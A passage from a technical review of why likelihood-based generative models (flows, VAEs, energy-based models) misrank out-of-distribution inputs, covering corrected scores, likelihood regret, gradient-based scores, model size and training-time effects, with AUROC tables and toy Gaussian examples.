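$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p^*}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\big]-\mathbb E_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x')\big].$$

Each training step lowers the energy of training examples and raises the energy of samples x′ that the model generates. If the model has put density where there are no data, some samples should fall there, and raising their energy should remove that density.

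But an exact sampler draws from each region in proportion to its probability mass, so it would almost never draw an outlier from a tiny region, even one with high density, and training would not correct the density there. In practice the samplers are approximate, and what they find depends largely on where they search. Contrastive divergence, a common shortcut, starts at training examples and takes a few steps from there, so it misses any high-density region further away.

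Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, designed a sampler that searches more widely. Their normalised autoencoder uses its reconstruction error as the energy. An ordinary autoencoder often reconstructs plain outliers very well because nothing in its training discourages this. The new sampler looks for images that the decoder can produce and the autoencoder reconstructs well, then refines their pixels. Training raises the reconstruction error of the resulting images. Because the sampler favours low energy, it may find high-density outliers that exact sampling would miss.

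The table gives AUROCs after training on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Uniform grey | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.963 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 0.887 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.006 | 0.650 | 0.175 | 0.655 |
| Earlier energy-based model | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| Glow | 0.384 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.419 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.639 |

Yoon and colleagues also trained models on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treated the tenth as the outlier, and the results depended heavily on the sampler. The average AUROC was 0.955 with the new sampler but 0.679 with contrastive divergence, about the same as an ordinary autoencoder's 0.677. Even with the new sampler, the model needed pre-training as an ordinary autoencoder to work well on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its generated images were also worse than those of models designed for generation.

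Energy-based training on its own gives no consistent advantage. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) compared normalizing flows with energy-based models trained in three ways, using image and tabular data. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is not comparable with AUROC. On average, contrastive divergence did 11.9% better than the flows, training a separate generator of samples did 4.3% better, and score matching, which needs no samples, did 4.3% worse. Results also varied widely between runs. With contrastive divergence, the score for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.32 for the flow.

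Energy-based models trained without labels also assign higher density to smoother images. When Elflein and colleagues averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, its density rose under these models but hardly changed under one that also learned to classify its training images. Energy-based models can use any network architecture, so the invertibility of flows cannot be the only reason for the preference for smoothness. Bottlenecks also improved detection of real-image outliers with all three training methods.

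### Subtracting what all images share

If shared local structure dominates the likelihood, a detector could try to subtract it. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, estimated an image's complexity by L(x), its compressed file size in bits per dimension. Across a dozen image collections, this had a correlation below −0.9 with the log-likelihoods of models trained on CIFAR-10. Their outlier score subtracts the complexity from the negative log-likelihood, also in bits per dimension:

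$$S(x)=-\log_2 p_\theta(x)-L(x)$$

A compressor that stores an image in n bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^-n. S is therefore a likelihood ratio between a general model of images and the trained one, and a high value suggests an outlier.

With Glow and a strong compressor called FLIF, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. But Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the inliers, and S also separated these from held-out CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.618 when it should be 0.5. Some of the improvement therefore comes from recognising the training images. This matters most for datasets similar to CIFAR-10, such as CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was 0.736.

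Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the test with held-out inliers and the PNG compressor. They also tried a second Glow, trained on Tiny Images, as the general model. The table gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood and of each correction.

| Training data / outliers | Glow likelihood | Corrected by PNG | Corrected by Tiny Images Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 |
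| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.979 | 0.795 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / LSUN | 0.996 | 0.968 | 1.000 |

The PNG correction improves detection when the inliers are detailed but worsens it when they are simple. A model trained on house numbers detects photographs well by plain likelihood because photographs are more complex, and the correction removes much of that advantage by subtracting complexity. Serrà and colleagues could not have seen this loss in their tests, because they trained their models on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, not on house numbers.

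The second Glow avoids this loss, and so does a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images. Correcting Glow with the PixelCNN++ also raised Glow's AUROC to 1.000 on all three pairs with SVHN house numbers as the inliers. But with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and SVHN as the outliers, the same correction gave an AUROC of only 0.166. The two kinds of model learn local structure to different degrees, and PixelCNN++ improves on Glow more for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN.

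Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh's version of the ratio divides the likelihood under the ordinary PixelCNN by the likelihood under the local one, and it needs no extra images. Its AUROC was 0.969 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.113 for the plain likelihood, and 1.000 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, compared with 0.074. However, they used only Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 as inliers, so they did not test the simple inliers on which the PNG correction fails.

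Glow also allows a correction without a second model. It sets aside part of the noise at each of three image scales, and the coarsest scale contains most of the information about objects. Schirrmeister and colleagues used only that scale's contribution to the likelihood and got an AUROC of 0.929 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was only 0.600, so even this part of the likelihood is poor at detecting small differences in content.

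### Why tables show the reversal less often

Columns in a table can measure different things, such as age and blood pressure, so there is usually no general rule for predicting one from another. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on one class of particle-physics measurements and used the other class as outliers, then swapped the classes. Across two data sets, the AUROCs ranged from 0.707 to 0.876. The likelihoods of inliers and outliers overlapped, but inliers always had a higher likelihood on average.

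*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* tests this on 47 data sets, comparing the likelihood of a flow with 13 other detectors. It counts a data set as a reversal if two conditions hold:

- more than a fraction β of the other detectors have a higher AUROC than the flow;
- even the smallest of their leads over the flow exceeds γ.

For β between 8/13 and 12/13 and γ between 0.3 and 0.6, none of the 47 data sets qualified. The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on only one of them, a set of yeast measurements, where it was 0.465. Seven detectors did better on that set, one of them by 0.0002, and the best scored only 0.632.

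The definition is open to objection because it depends on which detectors the flow is compared with. A flow with an AUROC of 0.1 would not count as reversed if most other detectors did equally badly, but a flow with an AUROC of 0.6, which ranks most pairs correctly, would count if every other detector scored 0.95. A single detector barely ahead of the flow would also rule out a reversal. But these details do not affect the finding, because no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any data set, and 46 of the 47 AUROCs were at least 0.5.

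Part of the proposed explanation is that these tables have fewer dimensions than images. Most have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. By the entropy identity, outliers with low enough entropy can have a higher average likelihood than inliers, even under an exact model. If the features are independent and each contributes to this gap, the gap grows in proportion to the number of features, while random variation between inputs grows more slowly. Higher dimension therefore makes an existing reversal more pronounced without causing it.

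The tabular study tests this on images by converting them to statistically independent components and training a fully connected RealNVP on different numbers of those components. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training data / outliers | 1,024 components | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
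| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

With fewer components, the reversal weakens but does not disappear, and detection gets worse on the pair where it already worked. We would expect both results if dimension magnifies whichever order exists, but discarding components also discards information that could separate the two groups.

The experiment also limits how much pixel prediction can explain. This flow had no convolutions and no neighbouring pixels to use, yet it scored 0.084 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. Wang and colleagues' single Gaussian, which had no neural network, scored 0.02 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Smooth images vary less than detailed ones in most directions, so a model can assign them higher likelihood without learning to predict pixels from their neighbours.

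The other part of the explanation is that features are less correlated in tables than in images. The study measures this by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of features. The ratio is at most 2% for four standard image collections but between 39% and 81% for four example tables. It was below one half for 82% of the 28 tables on which the flow was not among the top two detectors, but that percentage means little without the corresponding one for the other 19 tables.

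The kind of outlier may matter as much as the kind of data. In the image tests with the strongest reversals, the outliers come from a different dataset of much simpler images. Outliers in tabular data have the same columns as the inliers and need not be any simpler. The image test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is closer to the tabular case, and there detection using likelihood alone is close to chance, not strongly reversed.

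More expressive flows did not do better on tabular data. The flow in the main comparison was NICE, an early design that stretches space by the same factor everywhere. Its average AUROC of 0.858 was the highest of the 14 methods. NICE also beat RealNVP on every overall measure, and a more flexible autoregressive flow on five of the seven data sets where that flow trained stably.

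## How detection changes with model size, fit and training time

Researchers have varied the size, fit and training time of VAEs and flows without finding a consistent improvement or decline in outlier detection by plain likelihood. Larger image models should rank outliers too high less often if the cause is too little capacity, and more often if it is memorisation.

### Wider and narrower VAEs

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, tested the effect of size most directly, by varying the number of channels in a VAE's convolutional layers from a quarter of the standard number to four times it. The number of weights in such a layer grows roughly with the square of the number of channels, so some layers of the widest VAE had about 256 times as many weights as those of the narrowest. The table gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

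| Training data / outliers | ¼ width | ½ width | Standard | 2× width | 4× width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.198 | 0.176 | 0.193 | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.455 | 0.445 | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.475 |
| CIFAR-10 / single colours | 0.218 | 0.276 | 0.258 | 0.292 | 0.246 |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.125 | 0.237 |
| Fashion-MNIST / KMNIST | 0.608 | 0.650 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.812 |

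Width made almost no difference to how well the VAEs detected house numbers. The large VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 had begun to overfit and had a worse held-out likelihood than the standard one, but the reversal was about as strong in them as in the narrowest. Wider models did detect KMNIST better, so size can matter for particular outliers.

This experiment enlarged the family of densities by adding parameters but left the latent code at 100 numbers. A second experiment came closer to testing the bottleneck. A VAE is trained to reconstruct images accurately while keeping its codes close to a standard Gaussian, and a weight β sets the strength of the second requirement. The larger β is, the less information about the image the code can carry. Xiao and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN stayed between 0.153 and 0.194. The reversal therefore persisted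 across a hundredfold change in β, whereas the bottlenecks that Kirichenko and colleagues put inside a flow's layers did weaken it.

### Larger flows

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The flows with the lowest held-out likelihood detected outliers poorly. As the likelihood increased, the AUROC rose at first but eventually fell. Here too the number of parameters varied, which changed both the family of densities the flows could represent and how much of it the training could reach.

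Plain likelihood usually does fairly well on this pair because CIFAR-10 photographs are more varied than faces. Wang and colleagues' deep model scored 0.82. The experiment therefore shows that fit and detection can diverge even without a reversal, but it does not test whether a larger flow would correct a reversal.

Serrà and colleagues trained three sizes of Glow on CIFAR-10: two blocks of 16 steps, three blocks of 16 and three blocks of 32. They tested detection with their complexity-corrected score instead of the plain likelihood. As model size increased, the AUROC rose from 0.765 to 0.783 to 0.950 on SVHN, and from 0.641 to 0.685 to 0.736 on CIFAR-100. They concluded that larger models tend to detect outliers better, but called for a closer analysis.

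The second jump may have nothing to do with size. According to the caption, all three models used the PNG compressor, but the largest model's figures match the same appendix's figures for FLIF, a stronger compressor. The appendix's figures for PNG are 0.787 on SVHN and 0.683 on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the middle model's. The test also used the training images as inliers, so a larger model could score better simply by fitting those images more closely.

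### When a worse fit detects better

Li and colleagues also varied fit without changing the size of a network. They modelled the features that a ResNet-50, a standard recognition network, computes for ImageNet photographs as a mixture with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance matrix estimated from the data. They moved this matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. The held-out likelihood fell at each step, while the AUROC against photographs from classes outside the training set rose.

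One likely reason is the way a Gaussian measures distance. For a class with mean m and covariance Σ, the log-density depends on

$$(x-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-m),$$

which divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance there. Directions in which inliers hardly vary therefore count most. Modelling them accurately raises the likelihood, but they may have little to do with whether the picture shows an unfamiliar object. In a related test, Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated a known set of outliers from the inliers. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set of outliers worked less well on others.

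They also tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 resolution, scoring each image by the diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on its likelihood. The score was bad at detecting textures as outliers but reasonably good at detecting the plant and animal photographs in iNaturalist. When they added noise to the textures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never been trained on them. They tested only one model size, so the result shows that a large modern model can fail but not how failure depends on size.

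Size helps more reliably when the detector uses a recognition network. Li and colleagues compared twelve such networks and found that larger ones, trained on more varied data, generally produced features that separated outliers better. But progress was slow, and even with the largest network, a classifier trained on the features of both inliers and outliers scored more than 5 percentage points below a perfect AUROC on the hardest test.

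### Density answers a different question

Li and colleagues argue that these results are to be expected, because a detector needs the probability that an input came from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds of that are

$$\frac{P(\text{outlier}\mid x)}{P(\text{inlier}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{outlier})}{p(x\mid\text{inlier})}\times\frac{P(\text{outlier})}{P(\text{inlier})}.$$

A density model trained on inliers estimates only the denominator of the first fraction. A better estimate does not necessarily improve the ranking, because the numerator also varies with x.

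Their example has inliers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The model is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and an adjustable mean μ. The best fit is μ = 0, but this model treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although the outliers lie to the right. The AUROC of the model's likelihood is

$$\Phi(\sqrt2)\,\Phi\big(\sqrt2(1-\mu)\big)+\big[1-\Phi(\sqrt2)\big]\big[1-\Phi\big(\sqrt2(1-\mu)\big)\big],$$

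where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. It rises as μ moves left, because the model then flags only large values. The table also shows what happens if the outliers are at −2 instead.

| Model mean μ | Loss in held-out log-density | AUROC, outliers at 2 | AUROC, outliers at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 nats | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 nats | 0.500 | 0.919 |
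| Towards −∞ | Unlimited | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The models at −1 and 1 fit the inliers equally badly, but the model at −1 detects the outliers at 2 well, while the model at 1 does no better than guessing. So the wrong model helps only if it happens to be shifted away from the outliers. If the outliers were equally likely to lie on either side of the inliers, the model at −1 would average 0.71, well below the accurate model's 0.855. The example supports Li and colleagues' claim that the best density model need not be the best detector, but it also shows why an accurate density is a sensible default when nobody knows where the outliers will be.

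Learning finer detail can also make a density model worse at detecting outliers. Suppose half of a training set is dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half is cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is will typically rate a dog as 100 times less likely than a cat, although both are inliers. A model that learned only the proportions of dogs and cats would be a worse density model but better at detecting other animals. Li and colleagues recommend modelling a coarser description of the input, but admit that the right description depends on what the user counts as an outlier and may be hard to specify.

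### Refitting the model to each input

Likelihood regret, the score that Xiao and colleagues proposed, measures how much a VAE could improve on a particular input. A VAE's encoder normally proposes a distribution over latent codes for an image in one pass. The method keeps the decoder fixed and adjusts the encoder for 100 steps on that image alone. The score is the resulting gain:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\max_{\tau}\mathcal L(x;\theta,\tau)-\mathcal L(x;\theta,\tau_0(x))$$

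Here 𝓛 is the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood, θ is the decoder's parameters, τ₀(x) is the mean and variance that the trained encoder outputs, and τ is any alternative mean and variance. Because the decoder is fixed, the model's true likelihood for the image does not change. The regret measures how far the bound at the encoder's output is below the highest bound that any τ gives, and a large gap suggests an unfamiliar image.

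The AUROC rose from 0.193 to 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 0.201 to 0.988 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. It was only 0.714 for CIFAR-10 against faces. It fell from 0.982 to 0.924 with SVHN as the inliers and CIFAR-10 as the outliers.

The method works only because the code limits what refitting can achieve. When Xiao and colleagues refitted the decoder as well, the AUROC on SVHN dropped to 0.195, about the same as for the plain likelihood. A network whose weights can all be changed can fit almost any single image, outlier or not.

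Regret also became less reliable in large VAEs. On SVHN, it scored 0.868 and 0.875 at a quarter and half the standard width, but 0.814 and 0.790 at twice and four times that width. Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. An overfitted encoder makes poor proposals for unseen inliers as well as outliers, so the inliers' regret rises towards that of the outliers.

Cai and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, propose that likelihood regret depends on overfitting and loses its advantage when the model no longer overfits. In their tests, regret averaged 0.926 over nine sets of outliers for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. For a VAE trained on larger CelebA images, it averaged 0.877 over four sets, below the plain likelihood's average of 0.952.

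The choice of outliers could explain this difference just as well. Most of the nine sets were digits, letters, clothing or artificial patterns, which regret detects easily. The four sets used with CelebA were photographs of nature, places and textures, and regret scored between 0.808 and 0.929 on them. The CIFAR-10 VAE had scored only 0.403 on LSUN photographs. Unlike Xiao and colleagues, who changed the width, Cai and Li did not vary overfitting while holding the data fixed, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

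Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, avoid refitting by estimating how strongly an input would push on the model's parameters. Let g(x) be the gradient of the input's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters, and let F be the average of g gᵀ over inliers. Their score, ROSE, starts from

$$g(x)^\top F^{-1}g(x)$$

for each layer and combines the layers into one number. Dividing by F discounts the directions in which ordinary inliers also push hard. The calculation needs one backward pass per image, and ROSE processed about 110 images per second against 2.5 for regret.

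They tested ROSE on VAEs from half to four times the standard width. The table gives the AUROC after training on CIFAR-10.

| Outliers | ½ width | Standard | 2× width | 4× width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.809 | 0.907 | 0.851 | 0.822 |
| CelebA | 0.716 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.786 |
| LSUN | 0.536 | 0.526 | 0.516 | 0.529 |
| Single colours | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.919 |

Choi, Yoon and colleagues describe the score as stable, which is accurate for faces and LSUN but less so for house numbers (SVHN). Both ROSE and regret detected SVHN less well once the VAE exceeded its standard width. These figures do not measure how size affects the likelihood itself, which scored only 0.081 on SVHN at the standard width.

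### Training for longer, or on more data

Training time changes effective capacity while the family of densities stays the same. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with immature Models*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of traffic signs as outliers. The AUROC of the plain likelihood was 0.631 after 50 epochs and 0.550 at the end of training. Similarly, the undertrained flow detected faces better than the model that had generated its data. Stopping early does not help with every outlier, however, and in the 2018 experiments it would not have helped with house numbers.

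Most of their tests used a simpler method related to ROSE that leaves out F and checks whether each layer's gradient size is unusual. The table gives its AUROC for single images at an early checkpoint and after the full 250 epochs.

| Training data / outliers | Early checkpoint | AUROC, early | AUROC, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | Epoch 10 | 0.977 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Epoch 100 | 0.865 | 0.819 |
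| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | Epoch 100 | 0.541 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | Epoch 100 | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet / SVHN | Epoch 40 | 0.895 | 0.999 |

Montazeran and Köthe conclude that partly trained models mostly match or beat fully trained ones, perhaps because models learn early on the colours and textures that separate these collections. But fully trained models do better in the last two rows, and the best checkpoint depends on the training set. Montazeran and Köthe picked each early checkpoint from ten candidates, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of early stopping. An engineer with no labelled outliers would not know which checkpoint to keep. The methods that choose a stopping point from the losses need the training data to contain outliers.

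Longer training helped in *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to evaluate another model's predictions on scientific data. The diffusion model assigns a likelihood to the input and prediction together, and over 500 epochs of training this likelihood became more closely related to the size of the prediction error. This does not contradict the results for Glow, because anticipating errors is a different task from recognising a foreign data set, but it does show that less training is not always better.

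*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) varied the amount of data instead, using recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It started with five segments from each of 25 people, then added more people or more segments per person. The outliers were recordings distorted by resampling. Detection generally improved with more data, and adding new people helped more than adding segments from the same people. The exception was the plain log-likelihood, which detected outliers less well as the training set grew. More data normally makes memorisation harder, so memorisation is unlikely to explain that decline.

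### Both faults in one model

A model can both leave density in empty regions and memorise its training points, and the combination can be much worse than either fault alone. For example, with the two clusters at −3 and +3, 100 training points and the outlier at 0, a model could put 99% of its mass in Gaussian spikes of width 0.0001 on the training points and the other 1% in the broad Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 9.09.

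Most unseen inliers fall outside every spike, so almost all their density comes from the broad part. This contribution is 0.01 × 0.081 ≈ 0.0008 at a cluster centre and 0.01 × 0.132 ≈ 0.0013 at the outlier. Memorisation has removed the inliers' advantage, so their ranking against the outlier depends mostly on the 1% of probability that leaked into the broad part. About 4% of new inliers are close enough to a training point for its spike to raise their density above the outlier's, so the AUROC is about 0.04.

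The table compares this model with three others. The second row keeps the 1% leak but replaces the spikes with the correct mixture.

| Model | Training log-density | Held-out log-density | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad Gaussian alone | −2.52 | −2.52 | 0 |
| 99% correct mixture, 1% broad | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.9998 |
| Spikes alone | 3.7 | Below −1,000 | About 1 |
| 99% spikes, 1% broad | 3.7 | −6.8 | 0.04 |

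The 1% leak is harmless when the inliers keep their density, because 0.0013 is far below the 0.66 at a cluster centre. Memorisation alone does not harm the ranking either, because the spikes' tails still order unseen points by their distance from the training data. When a model both memorises and leaks, the leak outweighs those tails, even if it is much smaller than 1%. With only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the mass in the broad part, the AUROC would still be about 0.2.

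The broad component reverses the order here because it peaks at the outlier. If it were flat across the whole range, unseen inliers that fell outside the spikes would tie with the outlier, and the AUROC would be close to 0.5.

### Telling the faults apart

The easiest sign of memorisation to check is a large gap between training and held-out likelihood. The broad Gaussian has no gap, while the model with spikes and a leak has one of more than 10 nats in a single dimension. However, a model can still memorise a few examples when the average gap is small, as van den Burg and Williams showed in experiments with VAEs.

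Image models can assign higher likelihood to outliers than to held-out images even when the gap between training and held-out likelihoods is almost zero, as the 2018 Glow model did. Serrà and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, and its average log-likelihood per dimension was −2.20 on training images, −2.21 on held-out images and −1.19 on images of house numbers. The difference between house numbers and held-out images was therefore about 100 times the gap between training and held-out images.

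Samples give a second sign. About 49% of the broad Gaussian's samples fall between −2 and 2, where there are almost no data. For the model with spikes and a leak, about 99% of samples are near-copies of training points and only one in 200 falls in that gap. Someone looking at a few dozen samples would probably notice the copying and miss the leak. Samples will almost never reveal a fault that consists of high density in a tiny volume.

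The location of high-scoring outliers depends on the model. Along a straight line between training examples from different clusters, the density under the broad Gaussian rises smoothly towards the midpoint. Under the combined model, it falls from about 40 at a training point to 0.0008 within a distance of 0.0005, then climbs slowly to 0.0013. Under spikes alone, the outliers that score highest are those closest to a training point.

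High-scoring outliers that lie away from all such lines suggest a different fault. MNIST digits are an example, since Just and Ghosal's flat boundary separates them from clothing images, so they cannot lie between those images.

Held-out likelihood cannot replace these checks. Of the four models in the table, the broad Gaussian has the second-best held-out likelihood and the worst AUROC, while the spikes have the worst held-out likelihood and an almost perfect AUROC. Held-out likelihood is averaged only over inliers, so it would also have ranked the ordinary PixelCNN++ above the one that Zhang and colleagues successfully trained to exclude digits.
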